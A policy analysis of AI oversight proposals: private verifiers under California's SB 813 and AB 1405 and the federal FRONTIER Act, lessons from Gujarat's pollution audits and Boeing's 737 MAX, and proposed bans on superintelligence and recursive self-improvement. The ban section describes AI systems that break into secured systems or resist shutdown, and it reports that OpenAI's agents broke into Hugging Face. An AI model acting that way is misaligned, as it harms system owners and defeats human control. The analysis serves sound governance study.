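*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a much larger role for private inspectors. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that if industry writes the rules, companies end up making value choices that elected governments should make.

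Under their proposal, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators whose methods seem likely to achieve that outcome. Every car company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and switch later. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors data from the cars and can fine its clients. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients and can revoke the licence of one that performs badly.

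Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, since each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in better testing tools. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare companies some duplicate inspections even if each country set its own targets.

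Their example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. The government would license companies that do *red-teaming*, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would decide whether each company's methods justified "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to help make dangerous toxins. The experts would refine this standard as they learned more.

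The plan suits self-driving cars because accidents happen often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lax private regulator oversees five AI developers for ten years and lets each one's annual chance of causing a catastrophe rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. There would still be about a 60 per cent chance that no catastrophe happened in that time. The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods instead of their results, and they could then compete by being lenient in ways officials did not notice.

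*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how governments should reward private regulators. If regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe companies, the companies adjust their conduct to the current level of scrutiny, and the regulators have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught. Withholding it requires the government to discover what they missed.

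### What California enacted

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered developers protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 draft, the state Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity discourages care and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

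By May 2025 the protection had been weakened to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither form of protection. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a jury may count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer careless.

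The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for *independent verification organisations*, which the law defines as auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company they assess may pay them market rates, but it cannot control them or make their payment depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary.

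AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they offer or conduct audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

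The law forbids individuals from seeking a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted text omits this ban. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

Together, the two laws set standards for inspectors but do not require frontier developers to be inspected. They could still be useful if California later adds that requirement to SB 53, because the state would already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones.

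### Verification under the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill does contain such a duty. Besides the yearly compliance audit, a very large developer's verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's controls are adequate. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives entitles the verifier to unredacted records and to access to the staff and systems it reasonably needs. A developer may impose narrow security rules, such as confidentiality, but the verifier must describe any significant limit on its access in its report.

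At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The bill does not itself require the developer to carry out the corrections, although later regulations might. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

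The 72-hour deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce starts when the verifier concludes that the risk exists, not when it first sees worrying evidence. A verifier afraid of losing its client could delay the referral by continuing to ask for more tests. Requiring verifiers to report serious evidence within a fixed time, even if they have not reached a conclusion, would make this harder.

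The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to reach the required level of safety, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not implement. This incentive is close to the one *Both eyes open* recommends.

Under the federal bill, however, victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier. They would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. California refused to give developers legal protection in return for certification, but the federal bill would protect the certifiers. Without this protection, few small organisations would inspect a frontier model, because one mistake could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But it leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main penalty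 for poor work.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for polluters

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, 240 factories kept the old system. The other 233 had a new one:

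- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called *back-checking*;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing results and not simply using poor instruments.

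Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

The factories also polluted less. Their pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a moderate improvement that came mostly from the dirtiest factories. The reforms did not change the pollution limits or the penalties. Factories apparently cleaned up because they could no longer rely on a false report.

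The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It also involved a quantity that a second engineer could measure again. A compliance audit of an AI developer is fairly similar, because another auditor can check the same logs, but an adequacy assessment has no single correct answer to compare it with.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates judgements about adequacy. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving false data from a single sensor.

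The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long allowed selected Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, although Boeing paid them and managed their careers. According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), criticised this delegation as excessive. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its FAA representatives, 39 per cent of respondents said they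 perceived potential undue pressure.

Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. Better-paid or more independent inspectors might also have been misled if the company had hidden the same facts from them.

In January 2020, however, a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that delegation was effective and had contributed to aviation's excellent safety record. This is a fair point, since the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020, giving the FAA more control over which employees could do the work and penalising managers who interfered with them.

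AI verifiers would be separate companies, so a developer could not fire or promote their staff as Boeing could. But the developer could still switch to a different verifier.

### What the US texts leave out

| | Gujarat experiment | AB 1405 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | Random draw | The audited company | The assessed company | The developer |
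| Who pays | Central fund | The audited company | The assessed company | The developer |
| Payment based on a favourable result | Impossible, because the fee was fixed centrally | No express ban | Forbidden | Left to regulations |
| Repeat checks | Random sample | None required | None required | When the Under Secretary asks |
| Bonus for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | None | None | None |

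Under the FRONTIER Act, payment for a compliance audit may not depend on the result, and the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other. The Act leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary.

A ban on result-based payment does not remove the main conflict of interest. Suppose a verifier expects $10 million of profit if a developer renews its contract, and a critical report raises the chance of losing the renewal from 10 to 40 per cent. Writing that report costs the verifier $3 million on average, even if its fee for the report is fixed. If its licence is worth $20 million in future profits, the threat of losing it outweighs the $3 million only if the chance of being caught withholding the criticism is above 15 per cent.

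The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, the bill's closest equivalent to the Gujarat back-checks. But verifiers would worry more about repeat checks if the law required them on a random sample every year. Officials could also give all verifiers a test model whose hidden flaws the officials already knew. They could then base accuracy bonuses on the share of flaws each verifier found, even though no one can directly measure whether a real developer's plan is adequate.

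Paying verifiers from a central fund would be easy to organise. The bill already allows the Under Secretary to charge large developers fees for registration, and Congress could add a charge for verification. Random assignment is harder because verifiers need time to learn a developer's systems. The Under Secretary could choose a verifier at random for each developer every three years, excluding any with a conflict of interest. Verifiers would then no longer compete for clients, as Hadfield and Clark want them to, but they could still compete for bonuses and licences.

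### The evaluators available in 2026

There may be too few verifiers to assign at random. Hadfield and Clark mention METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit research groups that AI developers have used, and a consultancy that tested Anthropic's models for biological risks before Deloitte acquired it in 2024. Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers under SB 813. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by starting the verification duty a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier that can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no suitable organisation applied.

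Many inspectors will have to come from the AI companies themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making verifiers' staff sell their investments in the industry, keeping people who recently worked at frontier developers off verifiers' boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience. The first two rules should be workable, but a strict limit on staff from the industry could exclude the people best able to notice that a developer was hiding something.

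For now, most of the demand for independent inspectors comes from developers' own choices, apart from the outside evaluations expected under the EU's Code of Practice. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

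Embedded evaluators could notice problems that an inspector who visits twice a year would miss, such as a test that staff cut short to meet a release date. But they would depend on the company for daily access, and either company could withdraw its commitment, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development. Their position would be much stronger if a law let them report directly to a regulator, provided their pay from a central fund and stopped the company from removing them without the regulator's consent.

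## The proposed ban on superintelligence

Evaluators who work inside an AI company may slow it down, but the company can still build more capable models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the most capable kind. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both expire in January, as does the FRONTIER Act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim.

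The Act is a restriction backed by prison sentences, so people need to know what it forbids before anyone builds it.

### The definition changed in three weeks

On 3 September the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. If Brockman was right, Astra would have been an illegal superintelligence under the sponsors'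 first definition.

By 23 September the sponsors were describing superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only matches human performance no longer counts as superintelligence under this description.

The new wording still does not settle which people to compare the system with. A model tested in 100 domains might beat the average adult in 90, the average professional in 60 and the best specialist in 20. It would then exceed human performance in most domains on the first two comparisons but not on the third. The result also depends on how the testers divide up the domains, since a model that is very good at programming will do better if programming counts as ten domains instead of one.

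The definition's second branch covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, the campaign group ControlAI praised this branch for targeting the dangerous kind of AI without specifying how it would work. The branch also avoids counting domains. But nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer this from smaller abilities, such as hacking and long-term planning.

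President Trump has given the term a third meaning. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that he ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The order doesn't apply where a statute provides otherwise, so the bill's definition would prevail in court. Officials would still have to explain why their department's reports use the term for software that the ban allows, such as spam filters.

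### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits, and using it only inside a company would count as deploying it. According to Reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the traits include the capacity to:

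- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- enter secured digital or physical systems without authorisation;
- keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down;
- improve the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could hardly argue that they lacked the second capacity. The trait would also cover a model that a security firm uses to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks. The firm's work is legal under ordinary hacking law because its clients have given permission, but the model can still break in without permission.

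In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes from this description that the bill would outlaw the systems frontier companies are developing now. Caleb Max, who heads an industry association, told reporters that some executives might say they had already crossed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

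Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. A weak chatbot may have none of the traits the bill covers. The sponsors also expect a new federal department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model by making it less capable. This approach could work for knowledge of pathogens, which a developer can try to leave out of the training data. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because a model uses the same programming skills to repair a shop's website and to write training software.

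### What counts as greatly accelerating research

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason.

Suppose the earlier pace was one unit of progress a month and the new pace is two. If AI accounts for 60 per cent of the extra unit, progress without that contribution would run at 1.4 units a month. AI has then made research 43 per cent faster (2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43), and a year's progress would otherwise have taken about 17 months. The increase in speed is about 33 per cent if AI accounts for just over half of the extra unit, and 82 per cent if it accounts for nine tenths.

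A prosecutor could call any of these figures a great acceleration. The company's lawyers could reply that METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, while much of research is deciding which tasks are worth doing. Both sides could accept METR's numbers and still disagree about whether the company had committed a crime.

Reason considers "automate" an even bigger problem, because no adverb limits it. If automating any part of research is enough, the ban could cover programs that try 500 training settings overnight, which researchers have used for years. If the word means automating the whole process, the ban may not cover any current model. American courts generally resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which supports the narrower reading, but few engineers would risk prison by relying on it.

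A numerical limit would be clearer. For example, the law could apply once an independent evaluator found that a model halved the time needed for a standard set of research projects. The evaluator's estimate would have a wide margin of error, but developers would know in advance what the limit was and who would measure it.

### A pause without an end date

The House bill would also pause most work on *advanced* AI systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that were not already on the market. Many companies besides the leading ones can afford a training run of that size, so the pause would affect them too.

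The Standard's description of the pause mentions no exception for repairs. If a developer discovered that a model already in use gave good advice on making a pathogen, the developer would need to fine-tune the model to refuse. A pause meant to reduce danger should expressly allow such changes.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. This could take years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already had staff and decades of experience, took seven years to finish the framework for advanced reactors that Congress had asked for. The end date would also depend heavily on the president, who would appoint the department's secretary. A president who disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could shorten the pause by quickly appointing people willing to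 approve weak rules.

After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could inspect models, order a company to disconnect one from the internet, and have dangerous systems modified or disabled. The secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year and, unlike the FRONTIER Act's review, which can only raise its thresholds, could lower it when developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

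### Dissolution, prison and a ban from the industry

A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and forfeit its assets and intellectual property. A court could also dissolve it permanently, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could be fined and imprisoned for up to 20 years. Other employees could be banned from the AI industry for ten years.

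These penalties are far more severe than a fine under the state laws. For a company worth $1 trillion, even a 1 per cent chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $10 billion. But a judge might hesitate to dissolve a company whose software runs hospitals and banks. Prison is a more believable threat because it punishes the people who made the decision without interrupting service to the company's customers.

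The ten-year ban could discourage employees from reporting violations, because an engineer who told the department about a forbidden system might also be admitting that she had helped build it. Guaranteeing immunity to employees who report promptly would give them a reason to come forward, since reporting would protect them from the ban.

In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, so a team might train one to repair software and then discover that it can also break into computers. Prosecutors could argue that the team knew this was likely because earlier models had the same ability. Even if the team was innocent until the discovery, it would knowingly possess a forbidden system afterward. The law should give developers a short period to report such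 a discovery and secure the model.

Max also thinks the penalties are badly defined and probably unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court has struck down criminal laws so vague that ordinary people could not tell what they prohibited, and the phrase "could lead to" is clearly open to the same challenge. A closed list of measurable abilities would be safer from that challenge, although developers might then build something dangerous that the list omits.

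### Why supporters would act before any harm

Supporters of the ban think the law has to apply before a superintelligent system exists, because later remedies would fail if the system could kill or disempower everyone. A court can award compensation only if there are victims left to claim it and a company left to pay. An emergency order works only if officials recognise the danger in time and someone can still switch the model off.

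Some of them work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Both know the technology firsthand, but neither statement gives a legislature a way to estimate the risk.

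Supporters also present the bill as a way to enforce promises the companies have made. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said at some point that they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Such a promise is hard to keep because a company that stops alone gives its rivals a lead. A law that stopped all of them would remove that disadvantage, at least within the United States.

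Reason objects that the bill punishes developers for what their systems might do instead of for harm they have done. Governments already act before harm occurs when other dangers are severe. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making a nerve agent for war, even if nobody uses it. A chemist can identify sarin in a sample, but there is no comparable test for a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The objection is therefore much stronger against the precursor clause than against acting before harm occurs.

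Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agrees that Congress should act quickly to prevent irreversible harm, but he thinks the bill overlooks other methods, such as independent verification. Verification could reveal that a company was close to a dangerous capability, but it would prevent a catastrophe only if another law let officials stop the company.

### What a ban would give up

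Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian governments would build powerful AI first. His company would lose most of its business under the ban, but his objections still deserve an answer.

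About three million Americans die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a sixth of those deaths, or 500,000 a year, while human extinction would kill about 340 million Americans. Counting only the lives of Americans alive today, a ban is worthwhile in a given year if it reduces that year's chance of extinction by more than

500,000 ÷ 340 million ≈ 0.15 percentage points.

Under this test, somebody who thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone will easily accept the ban, while somebody who puts the chance at 0.01 per cent will reject it. Counting future generations would make the ban easier to justify. The 500,000 should exclude medical benefits that specialised models could deliver without superintelligence, because the permanent ban would allow those models unless they had a listed trait. The pause, however, would stop any of them that needed 10^25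 operations.

This calculation counts only the reduction in risk that the ban achieves. If another country would build the same system two years later, an American ban might delay the catastrophe without preventing it. Supporters reply that a system nobody can control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else, so China has its own reasons to stop. That argument would persuade a government only if it believed the system was uncontrollable, because a government that thought it could control the system would see America's absence as an opportunity.

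### Agreements that would bind other countries

The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against countries that continued developing superintelligence. Its ban would apply at home without waiting for other countries to join.

Support for a wider ban predates the bill. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. It called for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The Sanders and Casar ban, by contrast, is permanent. A conditional ban gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, though governments would still have to decide how many scientists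 must agree for there to be a consensus.

The statement does not explain how countries would check on each other. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft agreement that explains how they could. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold for the pause. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

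The following figures assume, as before, that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could break the agreement within a month, but it would need eight years to train a model with 10^26 operations. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to find a small hidden cluster before it produces a model near today's frontier. Hiding 100,000 chips would be far more dangerous, but also harder, because the chips would need roughly as much electricity as a small city.

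More efficient training methods would shorten these times. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then in three years 1,000 chips could do in one year what would take them eight years today. MIRI would therefore also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Its draft relies partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect such research, since a few people with laptops can do some of it. The research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, and it would restrict scientific work in a way the chemical weapons inspections never had to.

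MIRI acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Until that changes, the bill could remove the risk from American development but only delay the risk from development elsewhere.

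### Banning recursive self-improvement alone

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar also suggested a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he said might attract Republican support in the new Congress. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

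Others have similar plans. Representative Ro Khanna intends to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain federal safeguards were in place. Crowell & Moring report that it would also penalise employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled technical safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

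A narrow ban would be easier to enforce if it covered conduct instead of capability. The law could forbid an AI system to change the code, data or design of a frontier model unless a person had reviewed the change. Inspectors could check this in the company's records without deciding how intelligent the system was, and programmers could keep using AI assistants. But a company could comply without meaningful review by having one employee approve 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day, which would leave about 29 seconds for each. The law would need to limit the number of changes per reviewer or require reviewers to explain their decisions. The rule also wouldn't stop human researchers from building a superintelligence by using more chips.

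Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a delay instead of a ban. A company with a substantially more capable frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An authority could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

The delay would slow development less than its length suggests, because the company could keep using its old model. Suppose a team needs 180 days to build the next model with the old one's help, or 120 days with the new one's. During a 90-day wait, the team completes half the work with the old model, then finishes the rest in 60 days with the new one. The project takes 150 days instead of 120, so the 90-day wait delays the next model by only 30 days. If an authority extended the wait to 180 days, the new model would not speed up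 the project at all, so the power to extend the wait matters more than the initial period.

Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short, and says the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to any case-by-case regulation of models because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Official approval might only make dangerous work look safe. Their criticism would also apply to the Sanders and Casar bill after its pause, when the new department would approve advanced models one at a time.

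### Charters modelled on banking

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license AI companies as well as their riskiest models. She released the framework on 1 October but has not introduced it as a bill. An AI company would need a public charter to operate, as a bank does. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve those for smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each charter would need reapproval every ten years.

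High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Companies would have to maintain emergency shutdown systems that federal inspectors could trigger. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying. Prosecutors could therefore charge an executive who lied even if no accident had happened, without having to prove that a model was close to superintelligence.

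Asking Congress to approve each large company is a poor way to judge safety. State legislatures in the early nineteenth century chartered banks one at a time, and applicants with political friends had an advantage. New York replaced this system with a general banking law in 1838. Today a federal agency charters national banks, and an AI agency could similarly approve companies under published criteria.

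The framework also contains many conditions that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies would have to bargain with unions, pay for copyrighted works and stay out of retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. They could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, so Amazon would apparently have to give up either its cloud computing business or its own models. Some of these rules may be worthwhile for other reasons, but each gives the framework more opponents. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so a supermarket chain that built its own ordering assistant wouldn't know whether it needed a charter. Congress could enact the government tests, shutdown powers and sworn certifications on their own, and apply them only to developers of frontier models.
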